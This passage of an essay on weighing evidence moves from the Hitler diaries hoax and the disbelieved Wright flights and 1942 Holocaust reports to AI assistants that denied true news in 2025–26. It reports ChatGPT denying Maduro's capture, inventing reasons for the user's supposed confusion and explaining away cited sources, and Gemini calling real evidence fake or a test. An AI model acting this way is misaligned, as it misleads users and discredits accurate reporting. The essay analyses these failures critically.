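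Further agreement can reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, they pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls. Witnesses in a fair line-up often fail to identify even a guilty suspect, so a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up is biased.

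The diaries would have passed a rule that only counted sources, since Stern had three examiners working separately in three countries. This kind of dependence is harder to spot than web pages that copy one another, because each examiner did his own analysis and wrote his own report. An assistant could make the same mistake by asking three models to check a claim against one retrieved document. If the document is false, all three models may wrongly confirm the claim.

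### What Trevor-Roper saw and heard

Rupert Murdoch, who owned the Times and the Sunday Times, wanted an expert's opinion before he bid for the diaries. On 8 April 1983 Hugh Trevor-Roper, the author of *The Last Days of Hitler* and a director of the newspapers, flew to Zurich, where Stern kept the volumes in a bank. He had expected to study a transcript before giving a verdict, but that morning Charles Douglas-Home, the editor of the Times, asked him to telephone a preliminary opinion the same afternoon.

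On the plane he read Stern's summary of the Hess volume, according to which Hitler had known about Hess's flight in advance. He told his escort that this was rubbish, because Albert Speer, one of Hitler's ministers, had told him about hearing Hitler cry out at the news.

At the bank, Trevor-Roper found 58 volumes, a box of drawings and paintings, and a helmet with a note from Hess vouching that it was Hitler's. He did not read German easily and could not make out the old script, so Stern's representatives translated for him. They showed him the three handwriting reports and falsely told him that chemical tests had dated the paper to the right period and that Stern knew the officer who had kept the diaries in East Germany. By the end of the afternoon he had told Douglas-Home that he thought the diaries were genuine.

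The size of the collection had impressed Hugh Trevor-Roper, who asked himself who would forge sixty volumes "when six would have served his purpose". A forger paid by the volume would have had a reason to produce more. Heidemann told his employers that the price had risen from 85,000 marks a volume to 200,000. Harris reports that the increases made the company more confident, because it expected a seller to charge more to someone who already owned part of a set. The collection also seemed coherent, but Kujau had supplied many of the relics as well as the diaries.

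Newsweek sent its own historian, Gerhard Weinberg, four days later. He read the handwriting reports on the way and was willing to accept them, but he noticed that none mentioned diaries and advised the magazine to have a specific volume checked. He had brought a copy of the daily notes Hitler's valet kept in late 1943, which could have exposed a forgery, but the diary entries for those months were too sketchy to compare. Weinberg leaned towards believing the diaries, partly because he thought nobody would risk forging hundreds of signatures. Both historians relied partly on the handwriting reports, so anyone who counted five experts in favour would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

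### Secrecy, money and the delayed test

Stern wanted secrecy because it feared losing its scoop and believed that exposure would endanger a supplier in East Germany. That danger would have been a good reason to keep the supplier's name out of print. However, AP requires a manager to know who an anonymous source is, and at Stern only Heidemann had dealt with Kujau. Heidemann was also skimming the payments, which gave him his own reason to keep his colleagues away.

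He and Walde had contracts that let them veto outside historians. When Stern's founder, Henri Nannen, suggested bringing in recognised experts on Nazi Germany, his colleagues angrily rejected the idea because they wanted all the credit. By then, cancelling the project would have cost the company millions and ruined careers.

The secrecy also kept out the people most likely to recognise the fraud. Trevor-Roper had brought the telephone number of Eberhard Jaeckel, a German historian who had learned that some of the Hitler poems he had published were forgeries, which had also come from Kujau. Trevor-Roper did not call him because Stern's editor, Peter Koch, had asked Trevor-Roper in the bank to sign a promise to discuss the diaries only with authorised people at the Times. Trevor-Roper later said that Jaeckel would have warned him. Weinberg also recommended Jaeckel and could see that Stern did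 not want to involve him.

Stern could have tested the paper a year earlier. Frei-Sulzer had advised against it because modern technology could make paper look any age. Harris thinks that Julius Grant, a forensic consultant in London, could have found post-war chemicals in the Hess page within five hours. The Federal Archives sent nine documents to the federal police laboratory in July 1982, but the laboratory gave priority to anti-terrorist work.

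Henke, who was the archivist responsible for Nazi party records, recounts in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that he and Heidemann visited the laboratory on 28 March 1983. Its expert, Louis Ferdinand Werner, told them that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and that he wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding. Eleven days later, Stern's representatives told Trevor-Roper that the paper had passed.

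On 23 April he endorsed the diaries in the Times, writing that historians might have to revise the standard accounts of Hitler's writing habits. He had accepted the diaries over the background evidence against them, although the checks on them were too weak to justify doing so. He was already having doubts and told Douglas-Home, but each man assumed the other would warn the Sunday Times. Its editors found out that evening, with the presses running, and Murdoch told them to publish anyway.

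The Sunday Times got its money back from Stern and kept about 20,000 new readers, so the mistake cost its owner little. The public had more to lose because the diaries contained Holocaust denial. Two scholars recognised it immediately when the German broadcaster NDR asked them to examine the text forty years later, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference*.

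### Copied mistakes and post-war paper

At Stern's press conference on 25 April, Trevor-Roper and Weinberg expressed doubts and called for German experts to examine the diaries. Stern then let Henke choose three volumes. Henke's archive had previously seen only loose sheets and had learned about the diaries at the same time as the public.

Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage examined the contents separately so that neither would influence the other. They found a reference to a law that Germany had never passed. In an entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler tries to talk President Hindenburg out of granting a pardon that Hindenburg had refused three days before. Some government officials were still not convinced, so the archivists asked for more volumes.

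Four more diaries arrived, and in them Henke and Oldenhage found Kujau's sources. He had copied from the Nazi party newspaper and from Max Domarus's 1962 collection of Hitler's speeches, according to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*. Kujau repeated many of their mistakes and added his own. For example, Domarus recorded that Hitler had congratulated General von Epp on fifty years since joining the army, but in the diary Epp congratulates Hitler, who was 48. Copied mistakes are especially useful evidence because two people honestly recording the same day should agree about what happened but have no reason to make the same errors.

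Government laboratories found that the paper, binding and ink did not come from the 1930s or early 1940s. One binding contained a polyester that nobody had made before 1953. The archives announced the forgery on 6 May, eleven days after the press conference.

Experts had still not settled whether the diaries looked genuine. The writer David Irving denounced them on 25 April and accepted them within a week. Hamilton, the autograph dealer, correctly rejected them after seeing photocopies of a few excerpts. Time reported that he found the writing too smooth and consistent, but he had also told the magazine that the letters shook as though someone had drawn them. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, and he may have relied more on his experience with forgeries than on either feature of the writing.

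The physical evidence was much stronger than the handwriting evidence, because a forger works hard to imitate handwriting, whereas a genuine diary from before 1945 has almost no chance of containing a material invented in the 1950s. If such a finding is even 10,000 times as likely in a forgery, it outweighs three truly independent handwriting matches. The physical tests also required no comparison samples from Heidemann. Failing a paper test was close to decisive, although Frei-Sulzer was right that passing one would have proved little, since a forger can buy old paper. The materials could show only the earliest possible date of the forgery. Hans Booms, the president of the archives, guessed that the forger had worked in about 1964, some seventeen years too early.

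An AI assistant can't test a document's glue, but it can check the text for anachronisms. One diary entry dated June 1934 gave the justice minister a title that didn't come into official use until that October. An assistant would learn more from such a detail than from another opinion that the document looked authentic.

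## True reports that newspapers disbelieved: the Wright flights and the murder of Europe's Jews

AP and Stern published something false. Newspapers also reject true stories that seem impossible. That mistake is harder to notice because a paper never has to correct an article it didn't print. For several years most American editors ignored or disbelieved reports of the Wright brothers' flights. In 1942 officials and journalists in the Allied countries had reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews, and many of them thought the reports could not be true.

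### An argument from silence

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds. They spent the next two years improving their machine at Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, and on 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in about 38 minutes. The brothers described that autumn's flights in a letter to a French army officer, and a Paris motoring paper printed it.

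Scientific American did not believe the letter about the Wright flights. Its article *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, published on 13 January 1906, noted that the "alleged experiments" had supposedly taken place near a fairly large town, on a subject that interested almost everybody. It argued that American reporters, who were enterprising enough to come down the chimney if they found the door locked, would surely have discovered such flights and "published them broadcast long ago". Since they apparently had not, the magazine doubted that the flights had happened.

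An argument from silence can be strong. If someone claims that an explosion destroyed Dayton's city hall last week and no newspaper mentions it, the claim is almost certainly false. The strength of the argument depends on how probable the silence would be if the event *had* happened. If reporters would cover 99 out of 100 such events, silence is a hundred times as likely when there was no event, and a reader who started at even odds should end at about 100 to 1 against.

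But a flight reaches the newspapers only if a reporter hears about it, thinks it worth a trip, sees it, and persuades an editor to believe the story. If those steps have chances of 90%, 20%, 70% and 50%, the flight gets into print about 6% of the time. Silence is then almost as likely with a flight as without one, so a reader who had thought there was a 50% chance of a flight should lower that only to about 48%. The magazine's argument therefore worked only if reporters would have noticed the flights and their editors would have believed them.

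### Why the newspapers were silent

After the Wrights' first flights, their brother Lorin took the news to Frank Tunison, AP's representative in Dayton. The family's telegram gave the longest flight as 57 seconds, and Tunison replied that 57 minutes might have been news, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. A Virginia newspaper learned what the telegram said and invented the rest of its story, including a three-mile flight over sand hills and ocean waves. Four other papers bought and printed that story. Two Dayton papers published accurate accounts, but much of what editors elsewhere read about the flights was made up.

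According to Kelly's *The Wright Brothers* (1943), the brothers invited reporters to Huffman Prairie in May 1904, and about a dozen came. The wind dropped, the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Two or three reporters came back for a second attempt and saw a very short hop. None came again after that, so they missed the first full circle that September. They had reasonably concluded in May that the machine did not work, but the failures they saw were poor evidence of what an experimental machine could do four months later.

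Most editors nearby didn't believe the later reports. Passengers on the electric railway beside the field saw the machine flying and asked the Dayton Daily News why it had printed nothing. They came so often that its city editor, Dan Kumler, thought them a nuisance. "We just didn't believe it," he told Kelly. Luther Beard, managing editor of the Dayton Journal, heard from schoolchildren that the Wrights had flown around the field. He asked Orville, who confirmed it so casually that Beard decided it could not be important. Kelly, then a young reporter eleven miles away, read about the machine in a country weekly and felt so sure the story was nonsense that he never investigated.

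Experts had given them some reason for this confidence. Two months before the first flight, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in print that a flying machine would fall as soon as it slowed down and could not land safely. Kelly thinks editors saw such articles, though few ordinary readers did.

People in Dayton then cited the newspapers' silence as proof that the rumours were false, since some reporter would surely have heard about real flights. But the newspapers were silent because their editors had not believed the rumours. Silence from more newspapers would have added little evidence, because many of their editors made the same assumption.

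Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, drove 175 miles to see the Wrights and watched them fly that first circle. He described it in his magazine, Gleanings in Bee Culture, which carried the only accurate coverage of the Huffman Prairie flights in 1904 and 1905, according to the Library of Congress' *Huffman Prairie*. Root also offered his account to Scientific American for reprinting, but the editor did not use it. A ranking of publications by authority would put Root's bee journal far below a science magazine, even though he had seen the flight himself.

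The Wrights probably caused some of the silence. Kelly, whose manuscript Orville read and corrected, insists that they were not secretive. But the National Park Service quotes Wilbur as writing that they had flown "in almost perfect secrecy, except for the neighbors" by choosing times when no railway cars were in sight. In 1904 he also told their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, that they had decided to keep the experiments "strictly secret for the present". Wilbur's own words are better evidence than Kelly's later defence. They also weaken the magazine's argument, because newspapers would have had nothing to report if the brothers had succeeded in keeping their flights secret, just as if nobody had flown. Scientific American complained in the same article that the brothers would not hold public experiments, so it already had a good explanation for the silence.

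### How the magazine changed its mind

Scientific American had other reasons for doubt. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed to launch a man-carrying machine despite having far greater resources than the Wrights. The magazine also asked why the Wrights would offer their invention to France for a million francs before offering it to their own country. They had already written to the US War Department in January and October 1905. Both times, the department replied that it could not fund experiments, although the Wrights had not asked it to.

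The blog Observational Epidemiology (2020) defends the magazine's scepticism as short-lived and justified, because the brothers had claimed an enormous advance without offering proof. This is a fair defence of the article's closing request for more information, but a weaker one of its argument about reporters, especially since the editor could have sent someone to Dayton.

Henry Weaver, a businessman who had never heard of the Wrights, had already gone to Dayton in December 1905 at the request of his brother-in-law, a member of the French Aero Club. Kelly recounts the visit in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. It was too late in the season for a demonstration, so Orville introduced Weaver to people who had seen the flights. One of them, a neighbouring farmer, said the machine had gone round the field until he thought it would never stop. Weaver left convinced and reported to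 Paris more than a month before the sceptical article appeared.

Scientific American eventually used much the same method. In March 1906 the Wrights gave the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen witnesses. The magazine sent each of them eleven questions, according to the Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*, and eleven replied. On 7 April, twelve weeks after its first article, the magazine accepted the flights in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), which reported that the brothers had "solved the problem of the century". Kelly dates the magazine's change of view to an admiring editorial that December, but it had already accepted the flights in April.

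The Wrights had chosen the witnesses, and some were friends, so the sample wasn't neutral. However, the list included a bank president, a city official and two druggists, all of whom had reputations to lose, and a machine that circles a field for half an hour is hard to mistake for something else. Their first-hand accounts were better evidence about the flights than the newspapers' silence.

### The reports of 1942

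Allied governments knew of mass killings long before the most famous report arrived. In September 1941 British intelligence told Winston Churchill that German police were killing all the Jews who fell into their hands, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Riegner Telegram*. In May 1942 the Bund, a Jewish socialist party working underground in Warsaw, sent the Polish government in exile in London a report in which it estimated that the Germans had already killed 700,000 Polish Jews and described the use of gas vans at Chełmno. The Daily Telegraph in London published the figure in June, and The New York Times covered the report on part of an inside page in July.

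Eduard Schulte, the German managing director of a mining firm, travelled to Switzerland at the end of July with news of a plan to murder Europe's Jews. He told an investment banker, who told an official of the Swiss Jewish communities, who told Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva. On 8 August Riegner dictated a telegram at the American consulate, reporting a plan to deport between three and a half and four million Jews to the east and exterminate them "at one blow" that autumn. He added that the Nazis were considering prussic acid.

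By modern newsroom standards, this was a difficult source. The informant was anonymous, and the information had passed through two other people before it reached Riegner. It was also wrong on an important point, because the killing had already begun. But the telegram, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report* (1942), described the informant as someone with close connections to the highest German authorities whose earlier reports had been generally reliable. The information also agreed with separate reports of mass killing from Poland and the Soviet Union.

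Howard Elting, the American vice-consul who took down the message, found Riegner credible. His superior in Bern, Leland Harrison, wrote in an attached note that the report had the "earmarks of war rumor inspired by fear", according to the National Archives' *Telegram to Secretary of State from American Legation at Bern, Switzerland* (1942). Riegner had asked the State Department to pass the message to Rabbi Stephen Wise, the president of the World Jewish Congress. The department refused because of "the fantastic nature of the allegation", as quoted in The Holocaust Chronicle.

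Wise received the message anyway on 29 August, because Riegner had also sent it through the British government to Sydney Silverman, a member of Parliament, who forwarded it to New York. Wise took it to Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, who agreed to investigate and asked him not to publicise the message until the department could confirm it. Wise told other Jewish leaders and some officials but made no public announcement.

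Welles sought evidence from American diplomats in Switzerland, the Red Cross and the Vatican. In November four sworn statements supporting Riegner reached Washington, according to a first-person account in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report*. On 24 November Welles told Wise that the evidence confirmed his deepest fears, and Wise told reporters the same day. Newspapers across the United States reported the next morning that Germany had killed two million Jews and planned to murder the rest. Most ran the story on an inside page, and The New York Times put it on page 10.

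### How invented atrocities discredited real ones

During the First World War, each side accused the other of wanton brutality. In one famous false story, the Germans made soap from dead soldiers. According to The Jewish Press, Walter Laqueur's history *The Terrible Secret* gives the memory of this propaganda as one reason people in Britain, the United States, Germany and even Jewish communities were slow to accept the news from Poland. *Beyond Belief*, Deborah Lipstadt's history of the American press in the Nazi era, treats that memory as the most important of several "barriers to belief", according to History in the Margins' *From the Archives*.

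In September 1942, Vernon McKenzie complained in Journalism Quarterly that Americans dismissed all atrocity reports as propaganda. They had believed false stories in the First World War, he wrote in the article, which a history in the Reagan Library (2024) collection quotes, and were determined not to "be such simpletons that they would be fooled again".

These readers had a sound reason to be more careful. If propagandists often invent atrocities, a report of one is weaker evidence that it happened. Suppose a reader thinks such reports appear for 90% of real atrocities and 2% of imaginary ones. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which raises odds of 1 to 100 to almost 1 to 2. If the reader learns that the second figure is actually 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the odds rise only to about 1 to 67.

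The mistake was to apply that low ratio to every kind of source. Wartime governments and their supporters had spread many of the false stories of the earlier war to make people hate the enemy. The London Review of Books' *Who Knew* lists very different sources for the killings of 1941: Red Cross observers, neutral businessmen, conscience-stricken Germans, and Jews who had escaped. The Allied governments were also unlikely to have invented the story, because in 1942 they were not eager to spread it. The State Department blocked Riegner's message, and British officials worried that publicity might have "embarrassing repercussions".

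A reader who attributed every report to propaganda could dismiss any number of them. Someone had to check whether the reports were connected before discounting them together. Two of the examiners of the Hitler diaries had relied on the same bad samples, but the German mining executive, the Polish underground party and the Soviet survivor who reported the murder of Jews had no obvious common source.

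Wise's announcement included false details he had collected while waiting for the State Department, such as claims that the Germans were processing corpses into soap and fertiliser. The soap story would have reminded older readers of atrocity stories from the First World War, and a cautious editor might have taken it as a sign that the whole announcement was propaganda. But a false detail of that kind does little to discredit the central claim, because rumours grow around real massacres as well as imaginary ones, and Welles's evidence for the extermination campaign did not depend on the soap story.

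### Disbelief and other reasons for weak coverage

Lipstadt (1994) writes in *Assault on History, Insult to Truth* that for most editors and reporters the story was "literally beyond belief". They disbelieved it partly because they judged it improbable, knowing of no precedent for a modern state trying to murder an entire people across a continent. Their disbelief may also have been a psychological defence. Time's *Writing About the Unspeakable* quotes Willem Visser't Hooft, the founding secretary general of the World Council of Churches, who recalled that people "could find no place in their consciousness" for the horror. Someone in that state may read every report and still not act as though the reports were true.

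Historians disagree about how far disbelief explains the thin coverage. An article on History News Network accepts that false atrocity stories had made journalists sceptical, but adds that the war's enormous death toll obscured the murder of the Jews and that the Roosevelt administration wanted to play the news down. It argues that the press already had enough credible information and particularly blames The New York Times, which was unusually well placed to cover the story and influenced what others discussed.

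Officials also had a reason to keep calling the reports unconfirmed even if they believed them. According to Brewminate, some at the State Department feared that verifying the news would invite "further pressure from interested groups for action" to help the Jews.

If editors had held the story back only for lack of confirmation, they should have moved it to the front page after the November announcement, and most did not. This test is only partial, because Welles had refused to let the State Department announce the news itself, so the confirmation came through Wise, whom a sceptic could see as an interested party. That reason for doubt became much weaker on 17 December, when the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and nine governments in exile jointly condemned the "cold-blooded extermination" of the Jews. Disbelief plausibly explains much of the coverage that summer, but thin coverage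 after the declaration needs other explanations as well.

### What waiting cost

Wise announced the telegram's contents 87 days after receiving it and 108 days after Riegner's visit to the consulate. The killing continued throughout. By the end of 1942 the Germans had murdered two and a half million Jews, according to the publisher's summary of Laqueur's book.

Nobody can say how many lives an earlier announcement would have saved. The December declaration promised punishment after the war but no rescue, and Allied troops were far from the killing centres in Poland. A warning might have helped some Jews who had not yet been deported, but only if it reached them and they believed it. The effect on public pressure is clearer. After Wise spoke, Jewish communities in many countries held a day of mourning, more than 1,500 American synagogues held services, and the Allies issued their declaration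 within 23 days. An announcement in August might have started that pressure almost three months earlier.

A newsroom should require lower odds that a story is true when withholding a true story would do more harm, just as it should require higher odds when publishing a false one would. If failing to pass on a true warning is fifty times as bad as passing on a false one, odds of 1 to 50 that it is true are enough to justify passing it on. A false alarm in 1942 would also have done harm by strengthening the cynicism McKenzie described and making the next report harder to believe. But the harm from ignoring a true report of this kind was so large that a very high threshold was hard to defend.

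Attribution could have reduced both risks. In September a newspaper could have reported that an informant whom the World Jewish Congress considered reliable had described a plan to exterminate Europe's Jews, and that American officials were trying to confirm it. Readers would have known that the claim was serious but uncertain. Welles ruled this out by asking for no publicity until the report was confirmed.

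### Unconfirmed reports and refuted ones

According to the National Archives, State Department officials called Riegner's report "unsubstantiated" and thought it would be unfair to the American public to share it without some confirmation. That label was reasonable in early August. But the officials then acted as if they knew the report was false, and withheld it even from Wise, who could have helped them check it. Riegner had asked the Allied governments to seek "confirmation or denial". Welles began collecting evidence only in September, after Wise received the message from London and brought it to him.

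A report that nobody investigates will stay unconfirmed whether or not it is true, so the lack of confirmation is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). It counts against the report only when people have searched where they would probably have found confirmation if the report were true. The same condition applies when an AI assistant denies a claim because it knows of no credible reporting.

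Elting, the most junior of the American officials, handled the uncertainty best. He had met Riegner and could not verify the plan, so he forwarded the message with the comment that it "may well contain an element of truth".

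## Assistants that denied true news: the capture of Maduro and the year 2025

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, and Fortune (2026) reported it that day, attributing the news to the United States. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It also asked Perplexity, a search assistant whose maker advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's article at length.

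Gemini reported the capture. Claude doubted it at first, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and said Maduro was still in power. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting or official record supported the question's premise. It added that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

ChatGPT and Perplexity both wrongly denied that Maduro had been captured, although Reuters, AP and the New York Times had already reported it. Claude also doubted the news at first, but this did no harm because it then ran a search.

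### How missing information became a denial

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

If ChatGPT did not search, its input contained the question but no news. Its training text included many pages that described Maduro as governing Venezuela and none that reported his capture by American troops, so "Maduro is still in power" was a very likely answer. Developers also train assistants to challenge false premises, because otherwise they will explain why invented events happened. This training may have led ChatGPT to tell users they were wrong when it only lacked information, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

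The denial that Maduro had been captured treated a lack of reports as evidence, as Scientific American did when it doubted the Wright brothers in 1906. The magazine's argument was stronger, because American newspapers might have reported the Wrights' flights. Training text that ends in September 2024 contains no reports of a January 2026 raid whether or not the raid took place, so their absence isn't evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

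Perplexity's answer sounded better supported because it mentioned credible reporting, but without an up-to-date search, an absence of reports is not evidence that nothing happened. CJR calls the answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, because the date applied only to his presidency and not to the false statement that there had been no invasion.

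The question itself was the one piece of new evidence both assistants had. People ask why something happened far more often when it has just happened than when nobody has reported it. Suppose the odds that the United States had captured Maduro since the cutoff were 1 to 10,000, and that users ask this question a thousand times as often after a real capture as they do otherwise. The question then raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A popular hoax would also prompt questions, so the real ratio might be less than a thousand. At a probability of 9%, an assistant has good reason neither to assert the claim nor to flatly deny it.

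### The reasons ChatGPT made up

ChatGPT went on to suggest that the user had mixed the story up with real events. It attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "complete fabrication" in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

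The explanation was plausible in general, since headlines and rumours do confuse people about Venezuela, but ChatGPT made it up for this user, knowing nothing about what the user had read. After a model rejects a premise, giving a reason for the supposed mistake is a natural way to continue. The model can produce such a reason for any claim, including a true one, so the reason is not evidence that the claim is false.

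An assistant's false denial can do harm by giving users who believe it a reason to distrust the headlines that would have corrected the assistant. The Columbia Journalism Review worries that such confident answers persuade people that they have been manipulated.

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, gives a longer example, with transcripts from April 2026. More than three months after the raid, ChatGPT told the blogger that Maduro was still in Caracas. It argued that his capture would have dominated every front page and led to emergency sessions at the United Nations, and that none of this had happened. The blogger listed organisations that had reported the capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Congressional Research Service. ChatGPT replied that an AI search might have assembled the list, that the pages might be spoofed, or that years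 of speculation about Maduro's fall might have made a false story feel true.

ChatGPT had reason to doubt the list, since anyone can type the names of respected organisations. It also fairly described the newsroom custom, writing that "the burden of proof rises" when a claim would have enormous consequences. But a reporter who needs more proof is supposed to look for it, while ChatGPT told the user to bring sources and then explained them away. The transcripts come from one user and don't identify the version of ChatGPT, so they can't show how common such exchanges were.

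The same post reprints an account by the blogger Abe Gurko, who had a similar argument with ChatGPT in April about who was mayor of New York. ChatGPT kept naming Eric Adams, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. It eventually corrected itself, but when Gurko showed it his finished article about the argument, it again named Adams as mayor and said that Gurko could not publish the piece.

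In May the blogger behind In That Howling Infinite asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. ChatGPT withdrew its denial, then wrote that it had overcorrected and had no evidence for the reversal. That was a fair description, because the blogger had kept pressing it without offering proof, as someone spreading a hoax could also do.

### Expected behaviour or a defect

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems whose training data ends on a fixed date. Marcus similarly told the magazine that language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past.

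The Tow Center disagrees that the cutoff was the real constraint. When it put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concludes that the software had been inconsistent about when to search. Searches cost money and slow down the answer, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need one, but they don't disclose how the routing works.

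Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesperson, told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on it and may have answered from outdated data. If the system flagged the question because the claim was surprising, it put less effort into a claim that an editor would have checked more carefully.

Other tests that week also suggest inconsistent routing. Commenters on Slashdot got correct answers from ChatGPT on the afternoon of the raid. Marcus found the problem apparently fixed within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand. Any patch must have been narrow, because ChatGPT still failed a journalist's test on 5 January, the day of the Tow Center's successful retest. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) reports that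 ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but presented them as speculative. Later in the test it called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture.

The training cutoff explains why a model doesn't know about recent events, but it doesn't excuse the product's failure to search for them. OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose whether to search based on the question, and CJR points out that users can neither see nor control the signals behind that choice. CJR calls the failure to search on a plain question about current events "a product defect".

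The companies could reasonably excuse some missed searches, since searching for every question would be wasteful and no routing system will always be right. These reasons don't excuse the denials, because ChatGPT could have told the user, without searching, that its information ended in September 2024 and that it could not confirm or rule out the capture. A newsroom would call this holding, and an assistant loses nothing by doing it. One Slashdot commenter similarly wrote that nobody would have complained if the assistants had admitted they didn't know about recent events.

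### Gemini 3 and the date

A search would probably have solved the problem in ChatGPT's case. An earlier incident with Google's Gemini 3 began differently, because the user had already supplied the evidence.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes the exchange. The model had been trained on text only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it, called the material AI-generated and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini found the same headlines, accepted the date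 and apologised.

Some caution about uploaded material is sensible, because a user can forge an article much more easily than alter Google's search results. But Karpathy's claim needed little evidence because it was plausible. Developers need months to turn a trained model into a product. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of where models' training data ends, lists a gap of about four months between Claude Sonnet 4's official cutoff and its release, and about seven months for Claude 3 Opus. The public could not have used Gemini 3 in 2024. A model that assumes the current year is the year its training text ends will be wrong for nearly everyone who asks.

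Models also tend to date their own cutoffs too early. Anthropic gives Claude 3 Opus a cutoff of August 2023, but LLMLagBench records the model's own answer as 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, nine months before its official cutoff. The thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff may be one reason, and it could also help explain why ChatGPT got the president wrong in Republic World's test. The article gives ChatGPT's cutoff as August 2025, seven months after Trump took office.

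The "dead giveaways" of forgery that Gemini described deserve as much suspicion as ChatGPT's remarks about sensational headlines, because the images were, by Karpathy's account, genuine. Real photographs contain odd shadows and awkward lettering, and a model that has already classified an image as fake can cite them as proof.

### Search results treated as satire

Turning on search solved the problem for Karpathy, but it did not always work. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro some ordinary questions and read the reasoning text that Google displays with the answers. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality, because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. When the user asked for the best language models, the reasoning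 described real products such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as hypothetical.

When asked about Vance hosting a dead commentator's show from the White House, Gemini described the search results in its reasoning as almost certainly simulated and suggested that somebody was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It took the date supplied by the software, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

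ChatGPT lacked the evidence in WIRED's test, whereas Gemini retrieved it and then discounted it. More searching can't fix Gemini's error, because a model that suspects a test expects to see the same results whether they are real or fake. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10 to 1 that its search results are fake, and a skilful tester would produce results just like the real ones. Each new page then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds are still 10 to 1 after a thousand pages. Likewise, further reports could not persuade readers in 1942 who dismissed every report of mass murder as propaganda.

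A better starting point would be how often an assistant in public use receives forged search results, which must be very rare. The model can also compare the consequences. Answering from the supplied results will usually be right even in a test, whereas treating true news as fiction will mislead a real user. Gemini seems to have reached the same conclusion in practice, since its reasoning settled on treating the data as current reality and nearly all its final answers were reasonable. The user's main complaint was the wasted time. Displayed reasoning may not fully show how a model reaches its answer, so these examples show that Gemini produced the theory, but not how much the theory affected its answers.

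### Possible causes

Nobody outside Google knows for certain why Gemini reasoned like this. The explanation with the best experimental support is that training gives a model a built-in assumption about the current date, and that telling the model the actual date only partly changes this assumption.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured this assumption in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked models directly what year it was. They also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether the next word was more likely to be past tense ("was") or present or future tense ("is", "will"). The year at which a model switches tense shows which year it treats as current. In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, that year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

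The researchers then told models that it was some other year, using 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. A small model that they had trained to take the year from its instructions named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Some larger models had a similar gap. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

| Model | Named the year it was given | Verb tenses matched that year |
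|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

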